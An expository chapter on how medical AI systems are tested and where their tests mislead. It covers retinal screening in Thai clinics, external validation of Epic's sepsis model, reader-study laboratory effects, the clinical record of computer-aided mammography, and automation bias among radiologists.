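Some subclasses are absent from the test data because researchers exclude images. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, a study of algorithms that detect diabetic eye disease, left out the images of any patient who also had another disease of the retina. This makes the reference standard cleaner, but clinics also have to screen diabetic patients who have other eye diseases. Excluding blurred or dark images also removes subclasses, and the excluded patients may differ from the rest. For example, a cataract can blur a photograph of the retina.

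Other gaps come from the choice of hospitals. The retinal study used images from seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, and a test set from one clinic might have covered only one of those models. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, cites a systematic review in which the AUC of radiology models commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when researchers tested them on outside data. Testers may not know what their data lack. According to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*, many image collections do not record a full set of patient characteristics, and developers should also add other details, such as the make of the scanner.

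Some subclasses do not exist yet when the developer runs the test. For example, no chest X-ray collection from 2018 contained Covid-19 cases. New scanners and implants cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Only monitoring after release can detect the resulting changes in performance.

### The eye clinics in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for reading, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's AI system could, in principle, give an answer in ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

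Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Their study of how the clinics worked ran alongside a separate study of accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones to keep its answers accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

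Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought these images showed no disease and the trips were unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet added delays because each image had to go to a remote server. At one clinic, only ten patients got through screening in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure that covers only gradable images leaves out the patients whose images the system rejects. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy come to a clinic, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 and has 90% sensitivity on the rest. It finds 72 of the 100 that day. Whether the 20 with rejected photographs get a diagnosis depends on whether they can take time off work and travel, not on the network. If diseased eyes are harder to photograph than healthy ones, the system would find fewer than 72.

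Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, so the design was defensible. But the laboratory result did not include the rejection rate in a real clinic. A tester could have measured this rate beforehand by running the system on every photograph that a few clinics took in a week, including the bad ones.

The separate accuracy study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in Thailand. When the system classified an eye as diseased, it was correct 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. When it classified an eye as healthy, it was correct 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the specialists. These figures exclude patients whom staff could not photograph in either eye. The study ran at the same time as the fieldwork, so its good results do not show that anyone had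 solved the problem of rejected images.

Google has since licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that more than 600,000 patients have already been screened worldwide.

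### The Epic sepsis model

The second case uses hospital records instead of images. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

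They went back over 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It caught just 183 cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time, which is where an alert could have helped most.

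Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 encounters, so lack of data was not the cause. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

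The important subclass is patients whose sepsis no clinician has recognised. Epic's definition of sepsis left that row of the schema empty. A patient whose sepsis went unnoticed might have no billing code, and if a doctor noticed it late, the data would show a late onset. More encounters would not have filled the row, because they would have been labelled the same way.

It is hard to say how much of the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 reflects worse performance and how much reflects a different definition of sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on another definition. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the model, its AUC on the same patients was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions they used.

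The model's performance also varies by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. In 2024 another Michigan study found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients who had not yet received treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

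Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before the clinicians' first response. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

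The new figures exclude patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour unless one is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where they made up 30%, a sensitivity of 60% on the remaining patients amounts to detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases. Missing the excluded patients may do less harm than this suggests, because the study's definition of sepsis requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so clinicians had probably recognised many of them already. But a hospital that buys the model for its emergency department should know about the exclusion.

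In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the better second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Collecting rare cases on purpose

A developer who needs 139 cases of a rare cancer can search hospital archives for the diagnosis instead of screening half a million women. The search may find enough cases in an afternoon, and it is by far the easiest remedy for rarity. Its weakness is that it finds only the cases that doctors identified and recorded.

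Suppose a subclass consists of 60 obvious cases and 40 faint ones, and the original doctors named the disease in 95% of the obvious cases but only half the faint ones. The archive search returns 57 obvious cases and 20 faint ones. A system that finds 95% of the obvious cases and 60% of the faint ones has a true sensitivity of 81%, but it scores 86% on the cases the search returned. The search leaves out the cases that doctors overlooked, which are the ones a hospital might most want help with.

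Specialist centres introduce a different bias because they see patients whom other doctors have already found and referred, often with advanced disease. Taking rare cases from one hospital and disease-free cases from another is also risky, because a network could achieve an excellent AUC by telling the scanners apart, without detecting the disease.

Testers can reduce these biases. They can search for cases by the patient's later outcome, for instance in a cancer registry, and then retrieve the earlier image that a doctor had read as normal. They can take disease-free cases from the same hospital and period. They should not calculate the overall sensitivity directly from a collection in which rare cases are overrepresented. They can estimate s for the subclass from the collection, but they have to get its share p from a registry or an ordinary sample of patients before putting the two into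 the weighted average.

### Pooling data from many hospitals

Hospitals that each have a few cases of a rare disease can combine them. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) notes that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks for validation across "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites", with 95% confidence intervals. Three sites are better than one but still a small sample of hospitals. If 10% of hospitals use a certain scanner, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three hospitals picked at random will all lack it.

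Patients from the same hospital also tend to resemble one another, which makes a pooled sample less informative than its size suggests. A standard adjustment is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. Suppose ρ is 0.02. Then 139 cases from three hospitals are worth about 73 independent ones, while the same number from 20 hospitals are worth about 124. A developer with a fixed budget should usually prefer more hospitals to more cases from each.

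Pooling data from several hospitals can also hide poor performance at one of them. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis ranged from 14 to 37, so a single threshold would have worked very differently in each. They avoided this problem by analysing each system separately, and did so without moving any patient records between sites, which removes a common objection to multi-site testing. For a rare subclass, though, separate analysis brings back the original problem, because each hospital may have only a handful of cases.

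No amount of pooling recovers cases that every hospital excludes. If all 20 discard blurred images, the combined collection has none.

### Synthetic and edited images

A developer who can't get real cases might create synthetic ones. One proposal, from a paper covered by Physics World, is to use generative AI to build test sets with a better balance of patients and equipment, though the technology is still in development. The three main ways to create synthetic cases have different weaknesses.

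Simulation is one way to test rare or absent subclasses. FDA scientists have produced artificial mammograms by building a computer model of a breast, inserting a lump of known size and density, and simulating the passage of X-rays through it. The tester knows the right answer and can make the breast denser while keeping the lump the same. Simulation works well for studying known physical effects, such as that of a lower radiation dose. But a programmer chose each lump's shape, so the images will not include cancers that grow in other ways.

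Another approach is to edit real images. With RadEdit, a method from Microsoft researchers, the user marks one region of a chest X-ray to change and another to leave alone. Editing is useful for testing whether a network relies on shortcuts. The chest-drain study could not establish whether its network did badly on undrained lungs because the drain was missing or because the collapse was smaller. A tester could take X-rays of drained patients, erase only the drain, and run the network on both versions. Any difference in the scores would come from the edit, since the lung is the same. The tester would still have to check that the software had not left traces that a network might detect even if a radiologist could not.

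The third way is to train a generator on real images and have it produce whole new images that resemble them. If the training images include five cases of a rare tumour, the generator can produce a thousand images of it, but they will be variations on those five with features borrowed from more common tumours. Putting n = 1,000 into the formulas above would give a very narrow interval, even though the sample is still five patients. The obstetric result had the same fault, because its narrow interval was based on one woman.

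If the generator's training data contained no examples of a subclass, even that much information is missing. The generator can combine familiar features on request, and some of the combinations may be right, but nothing in its training distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones. An expert could identify the realistic images only by comparing them with real cases, and an expert with enough real cases to do this can use those cases in the test.

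Artificial images are therefore more useful when a system fails on them than when it passes. A failure gives the developer a reason to look for real cases of that kind, while a pass shows only that the system can handle the images the generator could produce. A generator trained on chest X-rays from 2018 might have produced images resembling Covid-19, since other kinds of pneumonia can look similar, but nobody could have known which of its images to trust.

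## The laboratory effect in reader studies and the record of computer-aided mammography

A test set with plenty of real cases of every important subclass would still not show how well doctors perform at work, with or without a system, because doctors may do better or worse in a reader study than in practice. Researchers have studied this laboratory effect mostly in breast screening, where radiologists look through X-rays of thousands of healthy women to find a few cancers.

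### How a reader study differs from the clinic

| | Reader study | Breast-screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an error | No patient is affected | A missed cancer or a needless recall |
| Share of cases with cancer | 10% to 50% in the studies below | Under 1% |
| Time | Often unlimited | A list to finish |
| Earlier images and history | Sometimes missing | Usually available |
| What the reader knows | Someone will grade the answers | A woman is waiting for a result |

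Some of these differences could either improve or worsen performance. A radiologist may take less care when no patient is at stake, or may concentrate harder because the readings are being scored. Extra time should help, while missing images should hurt because an earlier mammogram shows whether a shadow is new. However, *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most studies found fewer false alarms with earlier images and no change in sensitivity. Researchers have to measure the net effect because they can't work it out from a list of differences.

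### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Laboratory tasks differ most from screening in how common the disease is. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while targets appear in half the trials of a standard laboratory search task, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Radiologists should take into account how common cancer is in the group they are examining. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. In a test set where half the women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 75% chance of having cancer. In a clinic where 0.5% of women have cancer, a woman with the same shadow has about a 1.5% chance. A radiologist could therefore reasonably recall the woman in the test set and not the one in the clinic, even though their images look the same.

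Decision theory gives the general rule. The reader should recall a patient when

P(image | cancer) / P(image | no cancer) > [(1 − π) / π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where π is the prevalence. The left side measures how strongly the image points to cancer. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 0.01 at a prevalence of 50% and about 2 at a prevalence of 0.5%. The reader therefore needs evidence about 200 times as strong in the clinic. A network with a fixed threshold makes no such adjustment.

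People also seem to search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The leading explanation is that people apply a stricter threshold when targets are rare and also tend to stop looking too soon. Eye tracking supports the second part, since people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and more often fail to look directly at the target.

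Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. They took 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, gave them fictitious names, and added them to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Because the cases arrived slowly, the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists shared the readings, and none reported noticing that any image was not a regular case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

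The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They called 20% of the healthy cases abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

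A change of threshold alone does not fit these figures well. In the standard model, a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for healthy and diseased cases. Under this model, a reader who performed as the clinic did and relaxed the threshold enough to catch 88% of the cancers would call about 42% of healthy cases abnormal, rather than the 27% observed. The radiologists apparently also got better at distinguishing healthy from diseased cases, as they would if they searched more thoroughly. But 50 cancers is a small sample (the 95% interval for the clinic's miss rate runs from 19% to 44%), so chance may account for part of the apparent improvement.

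Prevalence was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic, because the laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not have raised the prevalence to 50% in a working clinic without anyone noticing, and a laboratory test at 1% would have required thousands of healthy images. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. That is plausible, but the 18-point gap still measures the whole laboratory effect, and prevalence is only the most likely main cause.

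Expecting more or less disease does not always change how accurate radiologists are in a laboratory. Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, telling them to expect a different number of abnormal images each time, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists' accuracy did not change, although their eyes moved more when they expected more abnormal images. One group was told first that 9 of the 30 images were abnormal and then that 15 were, so even the lower proportion was far above any in a screening clinic.

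Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, reanalysed a study of 14 readers whose ROC AUC had not changed with prevalence. They found that the readers' confidence ratings did change, as they would if the readers had moved their thresholds. Readers who apply a stricter threshold miss more cancers, even if their AUC stays the same.

Hospitals might try to counter the effect by adding fake cancers to the daily work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this in a simulated screening task. Volunteers found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled.

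### Two direct comparisons

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur's team had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The researchers mixed these with a common set that none of the nine had read there, and enriched both sets with cancers. They then compared each original decision on whether to recall a woman with the decision in the experiment. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = .035), and their results there varied less from one reader to another (P < .01).

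The difference in spread affects AI studies too. If a laboratory exaggerates the differences between radiologists, some will perform worse in the study than they do at work. A claim that a system "outperformed seven of nine readers" could then hold in the study but not in the hospital, even if the average reader performs equally well in both.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, ran a similar comparison with ten expert readers from the breast-screening service of New South Wales, Australia. Each reader got 200 mammograms that they had personally reported in the previous five years. Five readers took the test twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory set up to resemble it. Both times they had the women's earlier images. The other five took it once, in the laboratory, without earlier images.

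The researchers scored each decision from 1 (return to routine screening) to 4 (malignant), and measured how well the test scores agreed with the original clinical ones. Their measure, Kendall's W, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement:

| Comparison | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Clinic and test at the workplace, with earlier images | 0.72 |
| Clinic and test in the laboratory, with earlier images | 0.73 |
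| Clinic and test in the laboratory, without earlier images | 0.69 |
| Same test taken twice in the laboratory, by five other readers | 0.77 |

Radiologists often disagree with themselves. Even under identical conditions (last row), W reached only 0.77, so 0.72 or 0.73 is not much worse. Soh and colleagues conclude that test sets can describe a group's performance reasonably well if readers have the earlier images. Results for individual readers were less consistent. Sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic, but not significantly.

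This result is the opposite of Gur's, and Soh and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the information available to the readers. Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. An older comparison also found higher sensitivity in the clinic, where doctors could use ultrasound and magnified images that the test left out. Soh's team kept the information the same in both settings, apart from what they were testing.

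The explanation seems reasonable for the ultrasound but less so for the computer-aided detection, since large studies of everyday practice found that the software did not make radiologists more accurate.

How researchers choose the cases may matter more. Soh's team aimed to give each reader 10 cancers the reader had found, 10 the reader had missed, 20 false alarms and 160 healthy cases correctly passed. This fixed clinical sensitivity at 50%, or somewhat higher in the five sets where the team could not find enough missed cancers. Some of the misses were presumably lapses the reader would not repeat, so a second reading would tend to find more than half the cancers even if nothing else had changed. When the five other readers read one of the complete sets, their median sensitivity was 70% on both occasions. A study that drew most of its cancers from those a reader had found would have the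 opposite bias and make clinical performance look better.

*Radiologist Self-training*, a newer study, covers 562 first-time readings of seven mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists. They completed 325 of the readings at workshops and 237 at their workplaces, with no significant difference in performance overall. Soh's results for the workplace and the laboratory were also nearly the same, so the location itself probably matters little. However, because everyone in the newer study was taking a test, it did not measure how real patients and the rarity of cancer in practice change a radiologist's reading.

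The direction of the laboratory effect thus remains unsettled. A developer cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

### How the effect distorts claims about AI

A laboratory effect on unaided readers distorts the claim that a system is "as good as a radiologist". Suppose radiologists find 88% of cancers in the clinic but only 80% in the laboratory, with the same specificity. An AI system finds 82% in both settings because it gives the same answer to the same image wherever it runs. In the reader study, the system would find 20 more of every 1,000 cancers than the radiologists, but a hospital that replaced its radiologists because of that result would find 60 fewer.

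The error can also favour the radiologists. In Evans's experiment, radiologists found 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic. A system with 80% sensitivity would score 8 points below them in a reader study but 10 points above them in the clinic, although a fair comparison would also have to include false alarms. According to the review *Transforming Breast Imaging*, AI working alone on mammograms performs as well as radiologists or better, particularly in reader studies. Those results could overstate or understate the AI's performance relative to radiologists, depending on whether the radiologists in each study did worse or better in the laboratory than they would in the clinic.

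A study of AI assistance can give a misleading result even if unaided radiologists perform the same in the laboratory and the clinic. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. The software marks 68 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 that the radiologist would miss, for a total of 83.

In the laboratory, the radiologist considers each mark carefully and accepts 10 of the 15 useful ones, for a total of 90 cancers. In the clinic, where nearly all marks are false, the same radiologist dismisses 12 of the 15 and gains only 3 cancers. The radiologist also looks less closely at areas the software left unmarked, and so overlooks 4 of the 12 unmarked cancers that he or she would have found alone, which brings the total to 80 + 3 − 4 = 79. Using the software therefore adds 10 cancers in the laboratory but loses one in the clinic, although the software's sensitivity is 83% in both.

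### Why subset testing does not reveal it

Subset testing labels the cases but not the conditions in which a doctor reads them. A tester could split these 100 cancers into lumps, calcifications and distortions, and report the software's sensitivity on each. All three figures would be the same however tired the radiologist was and however many false marks they had seen that day. Splitting the results of a reader study by subclass would not help either, because each result would still come from the laboratory.

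Testing rare subclasses with readers may increase the laboratory effect. If an aggressive cancer accounts for 5% of cancers, and 0.5% of women at a clinic have cancer, it appears once in every 4,000 screens. A radiologist who reads 6,000 screens a year, the median for Soh's ten readers, would see one or two cases annually. A precise estimate of sensitivity requires about 139 cases, so readers in such a study would see more of these cancers than they would in a career.

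Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want a system to match human performance on the subsets of concern, so someone must measure how well human readers do on them. If the readers in such a study know that the rare cancer will appear often, they will probably find more cases than they would at work. The AI then has to meet a standard that real clinics do not reach. When a developer tests the AI as an assistant, the same expectation may make the AI look more useful than it would be in a clinic, because doctors who expect the rare cancer may be quicker to accept a correct mark.

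### Approval and spread of computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography marks suspicious areas and leaves the decision to the radiologist. Engineers began serious work on it in the mid-1980s. In June 1998 the FDA (1998) announced that it had approved the first such product, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, and said the device could reduce the number of women whose diagnosis is delayed because a radiologist missed something. Radiologists were to read each mammogram on their own before looking at the marks.

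Expectations for R2's ImageChecker were high. Before the approval, an FDA medical officer told the agency's advisory panel that the device could identify 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. In 2000, R2 publicised a study with more than 1,000 proven cancers from 13 hospitals and mammography centres, according to *R2 Technology highlights journal study* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

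Most of the early evidence concerned the software's marks, not the radiologists' decisions, but a mark on a missed cancer helps the patient only if the radiologist believes it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early supportive studies as laboratory work that measured how often CAD marked cancers on selected mammograms.

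Payment did more than evidence to spread the use of CAD. In 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. When Lehman's team published their study, Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, which came to more than $400 million a year in total.

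### What happened in practice

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and his colleagues published a study of more than 429,000 screening mammograms. According to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, an accompanying editorial called the study the most comprehensive analysis of computer-aided detection (CAD) in breast screening to date and described its results as surprising and disappointing.

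Seven of the 43 facilities in the study had installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the rate of biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but women screened with CAD had only 156 cancers, so the increase could easily have been due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

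The study was limited because it covered the first years of CAD, when radiologists were still getting used to it and mammography still relied on film. Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* that adoption continued "despite limited and conflicting data on its clinical effect".

Lehman and colleagues addressed these limits with 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to find women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening and before their next mammogram. This identified cancers that the radiologists had missed, but not those that took longer to appear.

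| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The overall difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.10). The upper end of that interval is consistent with an improvement of about one percentage point, from 87.3% to 88.3%. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. Unlike Fenton's study, this one found no drop in specificity. Radiologists may have grown used to dismissing the marks, or the newer equipment may have helped.

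The last row of the table covers 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists who used CAD and those who did not. Their odds ratio for sensitivity with CAD was 0.53, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.97. The odds are the number of cancers found for each one missed, about 5 with CAD and 8.6 without, so the ratio does not mean that they found half as many cancers with CAD. The published ratio also adjusts for differences between the patients.

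This result is less certain than the overall one. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among these as in the rest of the unaided group, the 45,990 included about 225 cancers, and the drop in sensitivity amounts to about 14 of them. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

### Why CAD did not help

False marks are the simplest explanation for CAD's disappointing results. According to Lehman and colleagues, CAD would at best help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. A radiologist who reads 6,000 screens a year would have to dismiss 12,000 to 24,000 false marks and act on six correct ones. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, a review, gives a lower rate of one to two false marks per case, but also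 cites them as the likely reason for the poor results.

A radiologist who learns that almost every CAD mark is false will reasonably start to ignore the marks. That could explain why CAD brought no benefit, but not why it would do harm, since a radiologist who ignored it completely would perform as if it were switched off.

Any harm from CAD could come from radiologists relying on it. CAD does not mark every cancer, and Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible, uncalcified lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. Experiments on automation bias that used wrong and missing prompts also support this explanation.

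Lehman's results by type of cancer also fit this explanation. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, often shows up as specks of calcium, which CAD tends to mark. Radiologists found it in 1.2 per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 per 1,000 without. Sensitivity for invasive cancers was 82.1% with CAD and 85.0% without, although this difference was not significant. If CAD draws attention to calcium specks and away from unmarked lumps, the total number of cancers found could stay the same while fewer of them were invasive, the more dangerous kind.

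The algorithms were also weak by current standards because they made so many false marks, although the cancer-imaging review reports that commercial CAD was consistently more sensitive than radiologists in enriched studies. If false marks fell at random at one to two per case, only 14% to 37% of healthy mammograms would have none. This problem looks less serious in an enriched test set, where far more of the marks are correct, and Kunar points out that developers typically tested CAD on such sets. A modern system that raises far fewer false alarms might avoid the problem, but radiologists might also rely on it more.

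The evidence against CAD also has weaknesses. The studies by Fenton and Lehman were not randomized. Some radiologists may have used CAD mainly for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse. The populations also differed. Non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the examinations with CAD and 49% of those without it. Lehman's team adjusted for race, age and several other factors, but could not adjust for everything. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD often did so at different sites, so comparing each radiologist's results with and without it did not remove differences in equipment or patients.

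Some studies favoured CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader with only a small increase in recalls. His study has the same weakness as Lehman's, since both used observational data.

The best evidence for CAD comes from a randomised trial of 31,057 women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it, and found virtually the same cancer detection rate. Two readers find more small cancers than one, so CAD presumably helped the single reader. But the trial did not include a single reader without CAD, and its radiologists may have been more careful with the marks than the average user in a busy American clinic.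 The trial supports CAD as a replacement for a second reader, although most American clinics had only one reader to begin with.

Together, the studies make a large benefit in American practice very unlikely. The evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers is weaker, because it depends heavily on the 107 radiologists.

The history of CAD supports a narrower criticism of reader studies than the one people often use it to prove, which is that they cannot predict clinical results. Lehman and colleagues also describe a large 2014 reader study of digital mammography in which CAD marks had no effect, good or bad, on radiologists' interpretations, which agrees with their own main result. A reader study could therefore have detected the lack of benefit, but this one appeared 16 years after the FDA approved CAD, when most American clinics already used it.

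## Automation bias and how it compounds a system's errors

If CAD caused some American radiologists to miss cancers, the likeliest reason is that they trusted the software when it marked nothing. Researchers first described this tendency, automation bias, in aviation, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It leads to two kinds of error, which van Zyl (2026) defines in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, a clinician follows a wrong suggestion despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In mammography, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, the first means diagnosing cancer on a normal mammogram, and the second means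 calling a mammogram normal when it shows a cancer. (The line blurs when a system scores every case, because a low score for a cancer is both a wrong suggestion and a missing alarm.)

Commission errors happen in ordinary care too. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. Omission errors are harder to trace because nobody records a prompt that never appeared, so most of the evidence on them comes from experiments.

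### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied omission errors with the R2 ImageChecker. An earlier British trial had tested this product with 50 readers and 60 cancers, but the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few for their analysis. They therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. A miss meant that the software either marked nothing or marked only the wrong places.

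Twenty readers examined the cases with CAD and found only 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the team gave them to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers that CAD had not marked.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But 12 of the 20 readers who used CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who did not use it, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain why the CAD group did worse.

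In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested modern AI software with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

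The rise in specificity is the reverse of a commission error. The software displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks scored 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. However, both changes could also have occurred if the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which always used AI. Automation bias may therefore not account for all of the 32-point fall in sensitivity.

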